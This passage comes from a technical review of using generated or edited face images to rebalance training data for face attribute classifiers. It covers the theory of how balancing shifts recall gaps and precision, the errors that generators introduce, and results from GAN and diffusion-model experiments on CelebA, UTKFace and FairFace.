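| False negatives | 75 | 40 | 80 | 45 | 155 | 85 |
| False positives | 45 | 95 | 50 | 130 | 95 | 225 |
| Recall | 0.850 | 0.920 | 0.600 | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.879 |
| Precision | 0.904 | 0.829 | 0.706 | 0.544 | 0.852 | 0.732 |
| Accuracy | 0.880 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.845 |

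Recall rises in both groups, but the 35 additional smiles detected in each group are a larger share of B's 200 than of A's 500, so the recall gap narrows from 25 points to 14.5. The 130 new false positives lower overall precision by 12 points. F1 falls only from 0.813 to 0.799 because the gain in recall offsets most of the loss in precision.

The gap in recall narrows because group B accounts for 50% of the smiles that the classifier had narrowly missed but only 29% of all smiles. If B had accounted for 29% of both, recall would have risen equally for both groups and the gap would have stayed at 25 points, but the false positives would still have appeared.

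Accuracy falls in both groups here. In other cases it can rise in one group, but an ideal classifier's overall accuracy on the original mix cannot rise, because its original predictions were already the best possible for that mix. A real network trained on few smiling faces from group B scores them inaccurately. Additional images can correct those scores as well as move the boundary, so overall accuracy can rise. The log-odds formula leaves out this benefit.

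The shift can be much larger than in this example. For blond hair in CelebA, the odds ratio between women and men is 15.4. Giving men the women's rate of blond hair would take about 20,000 extra blond men, and full balancing takes 70,242. After full balancing with perfect images, an ideal classifier would call a man blond whenever his original score was above 2%, provided everyone in the data who looked like him was a man. Since 2% of CelebA's men are blond, any evidence in favour of blond hair would be enough for the classifier to call him blond.

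### When one group is smaller

Group B can have lower recall even if both groups smile equally often. Suppose that among faces with a certain look, 30% of those in group A and 80% of those in group B are smiling, perhaps because the groups' mouths differ slightly in shape at rest. If 90% of the faces with this look are from group A, the classifier gives them a score of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35 and labels them all "not smiling". With equal numbers from each group, the score would be 0.55 and the label would be "smiling".

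The classifier now labels faces with this look as smiling, which is correct for the 80% of group B who are smiling but mislabels the 70% of group A who are not. If group A still supplies 900 of every 1,000 such faces in deployment, errors on those 1,000 faces rise from 350 to 650.

If $s$ is group B's share of the training data, Ma and colleagues show that the log-odds for appearance $x$ change with $s$ at the rate

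$$\frac{g_A(x)\,g_B(x)\,\bigl(\eta_B(x)-\eta_A(x)\bigr)}{q_0(x)\,q_1(x)}.$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ measure how common the appearance is within each group, $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ are the proportions of people with that appearance in each group who have the positive label, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ measure how common the appearance is in the training data with the negative and positive labels, respectively. If only one group has that appearance, $g_A g_B$ is zero, so there is again no effect.

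Unlike adding only positives, changing the mix of groups can lower the classifier's score. If 60% of group A's faces with some look are smiling and 30% of group B's, a change from 90% A to an even split lowers the score from 0.57 to 0.45, and the classifier starts to miss smiles in group A. This is one way the better-served group can lose recall. Ma and colleagues also point out that when the label is rarer in B, $\eta_B$ tends to be lower, which works against the improvement. Adding more of group B at its existing label rate may then not help it. If larger numbers do help throughout the region just below the threshold, and their other conditions hold, the gap due to group size grows at least in proportion to how far A's share exceeds one half.

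### What full balancing guarantees

Full balancing removes both kinds of imbalance at once, and it also makes the two labels equally common overall. Ma and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that for ideal classifiers it narrows the recall gap, $\Delta$, by at least a certain amount:

$$\Delta_{\text{before}}-\Delta_{\text{after}}\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,c}{\bar w_A\bar w_B}\,h\;-\;C\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

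$$h=\log\bigl(1+(\text{OR}-1)(\bar w_B+\kappa)\bigr)+c'\bigl(\alpha_1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\log\frac{1}{\rho_A}.$$

The three parts of $h$ come from equalising the label rates, the group sizes and the labels. Groups A and B make up shares $\bar w_A$ and $\bar w_B$ of all positives. B's share of the positives just below the threshold exceeds $\bar w_B$ by at least $\kappa$, and the density of positives there is at least $c$. Group A makes up a share $\alpha_1$ of the data once the label rates are equal, and its odds of the positive label are $\rho_A$. Scores just below the threshold rise at a rate of at least $c'$ as B's share grows.

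The subtracted term is the cost of imperfect images. It contains the generator error of each cell, $\varepsilon_c$, weighted by the number of images that the developer adds:

$$\varepsilon=\sum_c\frac{m_c}{4\,n_{\max}}\,\varepsilon_c.$$

Balancing is certain to narrow the gap only when the first term is larger than the second. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the generator error, so the error has to fall to a quarter to halve the penalty.

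A developer can check the theorem's conditions by counting. The positive label must be rarer in group B than in group A, it must be no more common than the negative label within A, and A must still be the larger group after the label rates are made equal. CelebA's blond hair label meets all three conditions when women are group A. Its label-balance term is 1.14, its label-rate term is at least 0.60, and its group-size term is at most 0.07.

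Other conditions are harder to verify. $\kappa$ and $c$ must be positive, extra faces from B must raise the scores just below the threshold, and perfect balancing must not overshoot and leave A with the lower recall. The balanced classifier must also not score too many faces very close to 0.5, since small errors in the generated images could change how those faces are classified. $C$ grows with the number of such faces. Ma and colleagues did not check these conditions on faces.

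Theorem 4 concerns accuracy and needs only the limit on generator error. Let $\text{Err}_{\text{bal}}$ be the error rate on a population in which all four cells are equally common. Then

$$\text{Err}_{\text{bal}}(\text{classifier trained on the balanced set})\;\le\;\min_h\,\text{Err}_{\text{bal}}(h)+2\varepsilon.$$

If the generated images are close to real ones, a classifier trained on the balanced data is close to the best possible on a balanced test set. Ma and colleagues note that a classifier trained on the original data may still be more accurate on the mix of groups found in deployment. When the original data match that mix, an ideal classifier trained on them is at least as accurate in deployment as one trained on the balanced data. If the original data are skewed because photographers or websites left people out, balancing may bring the training data closer to the deployment mix,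 and the conflict between accuracy on the balanced test set and accuracy in deployment then weakens or disappears.

How close the generated images must be to real ones depends on how generator error is measured. Ma and colleagues use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. If a detector shown equal numbers of real and generated images from a cell classifies 90% of them correctly, the distance is at least 0.8. If all three cells that need filling in CelebA had that error, $2\varepsilon$ would be at least 0.69. The bound would then allow at least 69 extra errors per 100 faces, too many for it to be useful.

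A classifier may do far better than this limit, because the traces a detector picks up may be unrelated to hair colour. Ma and colleagues say they chose the measure for analytical clarity and that others might work. In their experiments, they also tested SMOTE, an older method that creates data points by interpolating between existing ones. It often worked well, although it is not guaranteed to meet their condition.

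### Why a gap can remain

Full balancing equalises the numbers in the cells but not what the people in them look like. Blond men may have shorter hair than blond women, for instance, so fewer pixels show its colour. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both could still find fewer of the men. In symbols, the remaining gap is

$$\bigl|P_{A+}(R)-P_{B+}(R)\bigr|,$$

where $R$ is the set of images that the balanced classifier labels positive, and $P_{A+}$ and $P_{B+}$ are the probabilities that a positive from each group falls into it. More data and better generators bring a real classifier closer to this gap, which need not be zero. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, full balancing reduced the gap only from 28 points to between 21 and 24. The gap that Krishnan and colleagues found after racially balanced training may have a similar cause. Ma and colleagues therefore also propose a procedure,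 ACASA, that searches for a better allocation than equal cells.

### Generating images or reweighting the real ones

A developer can get the same balance without an image generator by making each photograph from a rare cell count for more in training. To match full balancing on CelebA, each real blond man would count 51.6 times as much as a non-blond woman. Ma and colleagues note that with perfect generated images and unlimited data, the two methods are equivalent because they give the network the same objective. Both also shift the log-odds by the same amount. So balancing causes the false positives that come from moving the boundary, even when a developer uses no synthetic images.

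Reweighting and adding generated images have different effects when data are limited. Reweighting has no generator error, but it relies on the same 1,387 blond men, and a large network may learn those particular photographs instead of what blond men have in common. Generated images can show new combinations of pose, light and hairstyle. However many images it produces, though, a generator can add information that reweighting lacks only if it has also learned from other collections. Ma and colleagues warn that with very few real examples, errors in the generator can carry over into the classifier, and in their simulations the results became unstable at the most extreme imbalance.

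Generated data usually did better than reweighting in those simulations and on a set of US criminal records. But the simulated data had 15 numerical features, the criminal records had 6, and the classifier was logistic regression. None of the data were faces. The theory itself covers only two groups, two labels and the recall gap, so it does not apply to race classifiers. Its results for trained classifiers also include an error term that grows with the ratio of parameters to training examples, so they guarantee nothing for a network with more parameters than photographs. For faces, the mechanism is therefore more useful than the numerical limits.

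### Wrong labels

One basic generator error with faces is producing an image that does not match its label. Suppose that 20% of the 70,242 generated blond men in a fully balanced CelebA were not blond. The training data would then include about 14,000 dark-haired men labeled "blond", ten times the number of real blond men. An ideal classifier could then give an ordinary dark-haired man a score of 0.16 for "blond", when the score should be near zero.

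In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) checked how often generated faces match their prompts. They asked each of eight text-to-image models for 100 pictures of every combination of two genders, five races and five age bands, 40,000 faces in all. They labelled each face with the FairFace classifier, which was trained on the FairFace dataset, and also tested the classifier on real photographs from the Chicago Face Database.

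| FairFace agrees with the intended or recorded label | Generated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.20% | 97.04% |
| Race, five categories | 78.94% | 86.62% |
| Race, Indian and Latino merged | 87.92% | 89.95% |

On five categories, about a fifth of the generated faces did not match. This figure includes the labeller's mistakes as well as the generator's, and the labeller was wrong on 13% of the real faces. Subtracting that 13% would not give the generator's error rate, because the real and generated sets contain different kinds of pictures and the labeller may make more mistakes on one kind.

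Much of the mismatch is between the Indian and Latino categories. Merging them removes 9 of the 21 points on generated faces, but only 3 of the 13 on real ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous images, and report that two of the models generated Indian faces that closely resembled Latino ones. They also showed generated faces to 19 people. Their answers matched the prompt for 89% to 97% of the White, Black and Asian faces, but they often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones.

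This makes it less likely that the problem is specific to FairFace. But the raters saw no real photographs, so their answers don't show whether the models generated the wrong faces or whether these categories are hard to recognize in any face. The people in the images do not exist, so there are also no true labels to check against.

The match rate also depends on the categories, the generator and the labeller. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), FairFace's race label matched the prompt for 95.7% of 1,832 faces from two models, while the label from DeepFace, another labeller, matched for 88% of the same faces. The test used four race categories and left out Latino and Middle Eastern.

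When a synthetic face does not actually match its intended race, a race classifier is trained on a wrong label. The mismatch is less harmful for a gender classifier whose results are compared by race, because the gender label is almost always right. Its effect there is that some of the images meant to improve results for Indian women improve them for Latina women instead.

### Narrow variety, artefacts and inherited bias

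Generated images can also be poor examples of their cell. Basu and colleagues looked through their generated images of rare combinations and found many that were irrelevant or unlike the target photographs. Even correctly labelled images may show too narrow a range of people and poses. If every generated blond man is young and facing the camera, the classifier learns little from these images about older men or men in profile.

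A prompt can also change more than the developer intends. When Wei and colleagues asked for an angry person without naming an age, 53.8% of the faces were aged 40 to 59, compared with 7.5% when the prompt named no emotion. An expression classifier trained on such images could learn to associate middle age with anger. For fearful faces, two of the models often drew people with their faces hidden, commonly behind both hands. A face detector rejected 21% and 29% of those models' images, and discarding them leaves a set in which frightened people rarely cover their faces.

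Artefacts are small traces of the generating process, such as unusual skin texture, that real photographs lack. They do the most damage when the developer generates more images for one label than for the other. In a fully balanced CelebA, 96% of the synthetic images would carry the label "blond", compared with 15% of the real ones. A network could learn to associate generated texture with blond hair and real texture with other hair colours. Some of the improvement for blond men would then disappear in use, when every photograph is real. Generating the same number of images for every cell, as Basu and colleagues did, removes this cue.

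Generators also reproduce the imbalance of their training data. Huber, Luu and colleagues compared three synthetic collections for identity matching with the real photographs used to train the generators in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023). White faces made up about 80% of one real collection and of the synthetic one derived from it. The share of men rose from 55.2% to either 66.5% or 60.5%. The published synthetic shares are 66.5% for men and 39.5% for women, which add up to 106%, and the figure for women implies 60.5% men.

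Some rare groups nearly disappeared from the synthetic data. People over 60 made up 4.0% of another real collection, but 0.6% and 0.2% of the two synthetic collections that came from it. Automatic predictors estimated these shares, and the age predictor chose the right age band only about 60% of the time, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Huber and colleagues also found that pictures of a single synthetic person could differ in apparent gender or ethnicity. This matters for methods that copy a label from the photograph that supplied the identity.

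Newer models have the same weakness. Wei and colleagues found that when the prompt named no emotion or group, Black women under 40 made up 1.3% of the faces on average, compared with the 5.3% expected from world population figures. Four of the eight models produced none. A developer can correct these proportions by naming the group in the prompt, but that doesn't give the generator more examples of the group to learn from.

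Rarity is a poor guide to which cells will have the worst images. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained generators on CelebA and FairFace, with and without a privacy method that limits the influence of any one photograph. They trained classifiers on the generated images and tested them on real ones. With moderate privacy on FairFace, rarer groups lost more performance, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the data and its loss. Under stricter privacy the correlation disappeared, and on CelebA it was weak at both levels. Performance on Latino faces fell by more than 20%, although they made up over 15% of the data. Archbold and colleagues suggest that labels such as smiling or eyeglasses, which depend on a small part of the face, may be easier to damage. Their figures measure the damage done by the privacy method, not the full error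 of an ordinary generator, but they are a reason to inspect the images of large cells too.

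## Experiments with faces made or edited by GANs

Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups used GANs to add faces from rare groups or rare combinations of attributes to a classifier's training data. Their generators and classifiers are now out of date, so their figures are of historical interest. Most of these research groups had to generate the rare faces with GANs trained on photo collections that contained few of them.

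### Changing one attribute and keeping another

A GAN generates each face from a list of random numbers called a *latent vector*, and *latent space* is the set of all such vectors. Nearby vectors give similar faces, so changing the numbers edits the face. But attributes change together. People in photographs who wear hats often wear sunglasses too, and a GAN learns this correlation, so moving a vector towards "glasses" tends to add a hat.

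Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, found a way to change the group a generated face appears to belong to without changing a target attribute, such as whether the person wears a hat. In the main experiments, the group was gender. They used a GAN with 512-dimensional latent vectors, trained on CelebA, to generate 10,000 faces. Classifiers trained on the real photographs then labelled each face for the target attribute and the group.

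Next they fitted a flat boundary through latent space for each attribute, with faces that have it on one side and faces that lack it on the other. The direction at right angles to the boundary is $w_t$ for the target and $w_g$ for the group, both of length 1. A face's group score is $w_g\cdot z+b_g$, where $b_g$ is a constant, and its sign shows the side of the boundary. For every random vector $z$ they then computed a partner $z'$ with the same target score and the opposite group score:

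$$z' = z-2\,\frac{w_g\cdot z+b_g}{1-(w_g\cdot w_t)^2}\,\bigl(w_g-(w_g\cdot w_t)\,w_t\bigr).$$

The last bracket is the group direction minus the part of it that would also change the target.

An example with vectors of two numbers instead of 512 shows the effect. Let $w_g=(1,0)$, $w_t=(0.6,0.8)$ and both constants be zero. The vector $z=(1,0)$ has a group score of 1 and a hat score of 0.6. Reflecting it across the group boundary gives $(-1,0)$, whose hat score is −0.6, so the hat disappears. The formula gives $(-1,1.5)$, which has a group score of −1 and still has a hat score of 0.6.

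Ramaswamy and colleagues gave both faces in a pair the label that the classifier had given the first. They reasoned that the first face more often belongs to the well-represented group, on which the classifier makes fewer mistakes. They added 160,000 pairs to CelebA's 162,770 training photographs and trained a classifier for each of 26 attributes.

### The cost in average precision

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured overall performance by *average precision*, which ranks all test images by score and takes the mean of the precision at each real positive. It doesn't depend on a threshold. If retraining raised every score equally, the ranking and average precision would stay the same, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would give more false positives, and precision in use could fall.

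Calculating the recall gap does require a threshold. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the one at which the classifier made as many positive predictions as there were actual positives in a separate set of photographs. At such a threshold, false positives equal false negatives, so overall precision, recall and F1 all have the same value, which the researchers did not publish.

| CelebA attributes | Average precision | Recall gap | Bias amplification | Score divergence |
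|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 that don't depend on gender | 83.9 → 83.0 | 16.7 → 13.9 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 1.1 → 0.9 |
| 6 labelled differently for men and women | 78.6 → 77.8 | 25.7 → 23.4 | 2.3 → 1.6 | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| 6 labelled inconsistently | 66.3 → 65.2 | 21.5 → 16.5 | 2.1 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.3 |

Bias amplification measures how much more strongly the classifier's answers tie an attribute to gender than the true labels do. Score divergence compares the scores of men and women who have the same true label. Lower values are fairer for both metrics, but a strongly negative bias amplification means the classifier errs in the other direction.

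The losses of about one point are smaller than their error margins of 1.4 to 1.9 points. But average precision fell for all 26 attributes, which would rarely happen by chance, even though all the classifiers were tested on the same photographs. The recall gap narrowed for 21 attributes. Grey hair, which appears in only 4.2% of the training photographs, lost the most average precision, at 2.6 points. Smiling and open mouths, which each appear in nearly half of the photographs, lost 0.1 points or less.

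For blond hair, average precision fell by 0.8 points and the recall gap narrowed by only 1.0. One likely reason is that the method needs an accurate boundary in latent space, and the boundaries were inaccurate for rare groups. The boundary identified blond hair with an average precision of 82.7 among generated women but 19.8 among generated men.

The improvement came from balance rather than from extra images alone. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added only the first face of each pair, which keeps the GAN's own skew, all the fairness measures were worse than with no synthetic images. Even the full pairs did little when the data were very skewed. One test used training sets in which 50%, 70% or 90% of the people with high cheekbones were of one gender. Adding the pairs changed the recall gap from 7.0 to 6.6, from 19.6 to 19.4 and from 31.3 to 32.9, respectively, and lowered average precision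 by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

Reweighting the real photographs narrowed the recall gap much more than adding synthetic pairs did, but it also lowered average precision more. Over the 20 consistently labelled attributes, ordinary training had a mean average precision of about 82.3 and a recall gap of about 19.4. Adding the synthetic pairs changed these to 81.5 and 16.7, while reweighting changed them to 79.6 and 5.7. Reweighting closed about 5 points of the gap for each point of average precision lost, compared with about 3 for the synthetic pairs. It also brought bias amplification to −2.8, which Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret as bias in the opposite direction.

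### Copying attributes from labelled faces

That method labels its synthetic faces with a classifier trained on the skewed data. *CAT* (Controllable Attribute Translation; Li and Abd-Almageed, 2022) instead takes labels from a small set of generated faces that people had annotated.

They compared the latent vectors of the annotated faces to find which positions control a feature such as blond hair. They selected the positions where all the blond faces had similar values, and also those where every blond face differed clearly from every face that was not blond. They then copied a blond face's values at these positions into a new random vector, which gave the new face both blond hair and the label "blond". Their generator, StyleGAN2, builds a picture in layers from coarse to fine. They changed face shape in the coarse layers, hair colour in the finer ones and skin colour in the finest. If they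 selected too many positions, the faces all looked alike.

The first experiment tested the synthetic images on sex classification. A classifier trained on the original CelebA already classified 98.6% of the test photographs correctly. Accuracy stayed at about that level when synthetic faces replaced half of the images in a balanced training set. When enough synthetic images of men were instead added to match the number of images of women, accuracy for men rose slightly.

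Facial attributes left more room for improvement. Here the baseline was a classifier trained on real photographs with equal numbers of men and women. The figures are means over nine attributes, and Li and Abd-Almageed ran the earlier GAN method themselves.

| Training data | Average precision | Equal-opportunity gap | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, equal numbers of each sex | 74.7 | 23.4 | 1.31 |
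| Real, resampled | 68.8 | 9.4 | −4.11 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues' method | 72.6 | 19.3 | 0.81 |
| CAT | 72.6 | 8.4 | −3.60 |

Average precision fell by 2.1 points with both CAT and the earlier method, but CAT narrowed the gap by 15 points and the earlier method by about 4. The change in average precision also varied between attributes. For big noses, CAT reduced the gap from 35.6 to 3.9, while average precision fell by 4.7 points. For blond hair, it reduced the gap from 10.8 to 3.5, and average precision rose by 0.1.

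Three things complicate these results. Li and Abd-Almageed present the gap in their main text as a measure of equal opportunity, which would make it the gap in recall, but in an appendix they calculate a measure with the same name from average precision. The bias amplification of −3.60 is further below zero than the value Ramaswamy and colleagues took as a sign of reversed bias. CAT's training set also left out some real photographs from the over-represented cells, so the synthetic faces may not have caused the whole loss.

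Resampling real photographs also did poorly here, closing about 2.4 points of the gap for each point of overall accuracy lost, compared with 7 for CAT. This ranking is the opposite of the one in the earlier comparison with reweighting. The two comparisons used different attributes, baselines and ways of rebalancing, so neither establishes whether synthetic faces close the gap with less loss of accuracy.

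For sex classification, Li and Abd-Almageed also plotted fairness against the number of synthetic images, which few researchers had done. Bias amplification levelled off almost at once. Two other measures fell quickly until the training data had 26,248 synthetic images of men, the number needed to balance the sexes, and then flattened out. This suggests that most of the gain in fairness comes by the time the groups are balanced.

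However, the curve's two slower measures only estimate how strongly the network's internal summary of a face depends on the person's sex. A sex classifier has to encode sex, so a fall in these measures doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes about men. The curve also doesn't cover hair colour or other attributes, where the cells are far more unequal.

### StarGAN compared with flips and rotations

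GANs can also edit real photographs. StarGAN, for instance, changes a picture from one category to another, such as from young to old. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (Deviyani, 2022), a final-year student project at the University of Edinburgh, compared StarGAN with much simpler methods on part of UTKFace. One of these filled the smaller classes with geometrically altered copies of real photographs, such as flipped or rotated ones. Each method made every class as large as the largest, with 7,434 images per gender, 12,944 per age class and 6,044 per ethnicity.

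The table gives accuracy within each class, followed by F1.

| Class | Original data | Geometric copies | StarGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.910 / 0.90 | 0.882 / 0.88 | 0.944 / 0.91 |
| Female | 0.870 / 0.90 | 0.873 / 0.88 | 0.891 / 0.90 |
| Old | 0.604 / 0.74 | 0.936 / 0.92 | 0.801 / 0.88 |
| Young | 0.981 / 0.83 | 0.890 / 0.91 | 0.975 / 0.90 |
| White | 0.838 / 0.81 | 0.846 / 0.82 | 0.854 / 0.84 |
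| Black | 0.862 / 0.87 | 0.894 / 0.90 | 0.886 / 0.90 |
| Asian | 0.752 / 0.80 | 0.824 / 0.88 | 0.892 / 0.89 |
| Indian | 0.800 / 0.77 | 0.846 / 0.83 | 0.854 / 0.86 |

StarGAN did best for gender and ethnicity, and geometric copies for age. Averaged over the four ethnicities, accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.2% with StarGAN and to 85.3% with geometric copies. Training StarGAN and generating its images took 40 to 50 hours, while the copies took a few minutes, so Deviyani recommends the copies as the better compromise. For gender, though, the copies lowered mean accuracy from 89.0% with the original data to 87.8%.

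On another collection of faces, LFWA+, geometric copies raised the mean accuracy for ethnicity only from 61.3% to 63.6%, while StarGAN raised it to 74.1%. The copies may have helped so little with unfamiliar photographs because a flipped photograph still shows the same person in the same light. Image quality also mattered. A third kind of generator, a variational autoencoder, produced blurry faces, and accuracy for Indian faces in UTKFace fell from 80.0% to 46.2%.

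Deviyani's overall accuracies are means over the classes, so they give every class equal weight. The test also seems to have used about as many old faces as young ones, because the F1 scores for age don't fit the accuracies otherwise. The training data had roughly 1,280 old faces and 12,944 young ones. If a test set had that mix, the original classifier would be right for about 94.7% of faces, the one trained on geometric copies for 89.4% and the one trained with StarGAN for 95.9%. Geometric copies, which gave the best result for age, would then lower overall accuracy by more than 5 points.

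### A race classifier with contradictory results

When Schaap and colleagues added "Indian" images to a race classifier's training data, its accuracy for "Others" fell from 47.8% to 6.1% on FairFace and from 65.9% to 2.7% on UTKFace. These figures come from Schaap's master's thesis, a longer account of the work. The added images were altered photographs, so a GAN did not cause the drop.

F1 for Indian faces, which the added images were meant to help, fell from 0.55 to 0.52 on FairFace and from 0.68 to 0.66 on UTKFace. On FairFace, the mean F1 over all five labels also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55, but accuracy for White faces rose from 52.0% to 84.2%, even though no images of White faces were added. Some of these changes may come from the additional training rather than the new images, because the team continued to train the same network.

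After dropping the "Others" category, they compared several ways of balancing UTKFace, including adding faces made with StyleGAN. Their accounts of the results conflict. In the abstract of the 2024 paper, they describe balancing with GAN images and report that the interventions "effectively reduce bias". In the discussion, they say that StyleGAN images did particularly well when real ones were scarce. In the conclusion, they say that adding StyleGAN images gave the worst fairness of the methods compared, probably because StyleGAN is itself biased.

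Two tables in the thesis support the abstract. "Gap" is the average equalized-odds gap between labels, and lower is fairer.

| Training data | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace gap | FairFace accuracy | FairFace gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UTKFace | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Undersampled | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Oversampled | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Flips, rotations and zooms | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
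| StyleGAN faces | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

StyleGAN faces gave the smallest gap on UTKFace and the second smallest on FairFace, with no loss of accuracy on either. But the text of the same thesis calls them the worst, based on a chart of ten runs with 4,000 images in every class.

The two results may come from different training sets, or someone may have confused whether a high or a low value of the measure is bad. In one of the paper's experiments, extra images went to the class with the highest gap. In another, they went to the class with the lowest, as if a low value were bad. The paper's discussion also describes UTKFace supplemented with real FairFace photographs as the worst training set, while the thesis says that this set had the lowest gap. Until someone reruns the comparison, it is weak evidence for or against StyleGAN faces.

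### Searching for rare faces

Jain, Dholakia and colleagues (2024) measured the skew in StyleGAN2's output in *Zero-Shot Demographically Unbiased Image Generation From an Existing Biased StyleGAN*. They generated 10,000 random faces, and an automatic classifier labelled over 6,500 of them Caucasian, 171 African and 26 Indian. At that rate, it would take about 385,000 random draws to get 1,000 Indian faces.

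Random sampling took more than 12 hours per 1,000 Indian or Black faces, so the researchers searched near faces they had already found. The program draws random vectors until the classifier labels the resulting face as, say, Indian. It then makes small random changes to that vector and queues the new vectors that are further from the starting point. If the classifier gives the next face in the queue the same label, the program keeps the face and changes its vector in the same way. Otherwise, it stops searching in that direction. This method took 32 minutes or less per 1,000 faces for any group.

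The search can find only faces that the GAN can generate and the classifier can recognise. Most of the "Middle Eastern" faces it returned were men, which Jain and colleagues attribute either to the classifier or to a lack of Middle Eastern women in the latent space.

Researchers generated 50,000 synthetic people for each of six racial groups, with 45 pictures of each person. They trained networks first on these pictures and then on real photographs. For identity matching, the largest gains came with a system called ElasticFace.

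| Group | Real photographs only | Synthetic faces first |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 74.97% | 81.10% |
| Asian | 71.31% | 76.23% |
| Caucasian | 77.78% | 84.62% |
| African | 70.92% | 77.08% |

Every group gained, but Caucasians gained the most, so the difference between the best and worst groups grew from 6.9 to 8.4 points. With two other matching systems, the difference shrank by 2.0 and 2.6 points.

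*Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* (2023) had suggested that the method would also suit classifiers of age, ethnicity, gender and emotion. The later experiments showed little effect on race and gender classification. Overall accuracy was slightly higher than with real photographs alone, but Jain and colleagues did not consider the improvement significant. On FairFace, the gender classifier's accuracy became more equal between men and women and slightly less equal between races. Jain and colleagues attribute the small effect to the balance of the real data, which fits FairFace better than UTKFace, a dataset they describe as racially unbalanced.

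### Which studies found an overall loss

Two of the five projects found an overall loss with GAN images, both measured in average precision on CelebA attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a loss of about 1 point. CAT's loss was 2.1 points compared with the sex-balanced version of CelebA, but only about 1 point (from 74.1 to 73.0) compared with the original CelebA over a wider set of attributes.

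CAT's sex classifier and the race and gender classifiers of Jain and colleagues showed no clear loss of overall accuracy. CAT's classifier was already close to the highest accuracy it could reach, and those of Jain and colleagues were trained on large datasets of real images. Deviyani's StarGAN classifiers improved on average, but on a test that gave rare classes as much weight as common ones.

The accuracy tables show no loss from adding Schaap and colleagues' StyleGAN faces, but the contradictions about fairness mean there is no reliable evidence of a fairness gain either. None of the five projects published pooled precision, recall and F1 before and after adding GAN images, so their results cannot show how much of any loss would come from missed positives and how much from false alarms.

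## Experiments with faces from diffusion models

A GAN trained on a skewed photo collection has few examples of the rare faces to learn from. Text-to-image diffusion models learn from much larger collections of captioned pictures, so a developer can prompt one for a blond man even if the classifier's training data contain few blond men. But the generated images may not resemble the photographs the classifier will have to label. Basu and colleagues compared four ways of generating such images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a version from 2022, and tested the resulting classifiers on CelebA and UTKFace.

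### From plain prompts to clustered DreamBooth

The simplest way to generate these faces is to leave the generator as it is and write a prompt such as "photo of a male person with blond hair". For the non-blond label, Basu and colleagues put "blond hair" in a negative prompt, which lists what the generator should avoid.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to train a generator further. It leaves each large table of weights $W$ unchanged and learns a correction made from two thin tables:

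$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$. Basu and colleagues set $r$ to 16, so a 1,000 × 1,000 table of a million weights needs only 32,000 new numbers. They trained a separate correction for each cell, using the same number of photographs for every cell in a dataset. That number was the size of the smallest cell, which was 1,387 for CelebA and 103 for UTKFace.

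DreamBooth trains a generator to associate an invented word with a particular subject, such as one dog, using three to five pictures. Basu and colleagues used 100 photographs from each cell. Because a cell such as blond men contains many different people rather than one subject, they also tried *clustered DreamBooth*, which groups each cell's photographs by visual similarity and trains a generator on each cluster. They used 20 clusters per cell for CelebA and 5 for UTKFace, for a total of 80 and 20 generators respectively.

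Further training brought the images closer to the dataset. The usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance, is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics. For blond men in CelebA, it fell from 92.5 with plain prompts to 58.5 with DreamBooth and 46.9 with clustered DreamBooth. The CLIP filter made a smaller difference. With clustered DreamBooth on CelebA, replacing the filter with random selection lowered worst-group accuracy from 84.1% to 81.1% and average accuracy from 88.4% to 87.0%.

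### Large gains on CelebA, mixed results on UTKFace

Basu and colleagues compared their two-stage training with FFR and Group-DRO. Their method trains first on Stable Diffusion images, then refits only the last layer on real photographs. FFR, an earlier method by Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, starts the same way but then retrains the whole network on real photographs. Group-DRO uses no synthetic images. During training, it concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, so it needs a group label for every training photograph.

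| Method | CelebA worst | CelebA average | UTKFace worst | UTKFace average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8 | 94.9 | 74.3 | 84.5 |
| FFR | 68.9 | 85.7 | 67.4 | 81.4 |
| Plain prompts | 76.4 | 84.2 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | 87.2 | 68.6 | 85.6 |
| DreamBooth | 82.1 | 87.9 | 57.9 | 80.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 84.1 | 88.4 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Group-DRO | 88.9 | 92.9 | 81.6 | 85.9 |

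On CelebA, every method greatly raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy. Clustered DreamBooth raised worst-group accuracy by 36.3 points and lowered average accuracy by 6.5. On UTKFace, where the classifier predicts gender and the groups are adults and children, the same method raised worst-group accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.0. Its worst-group accuracy varied by about 1.2 points over three runs, so the gain may be due to chance.

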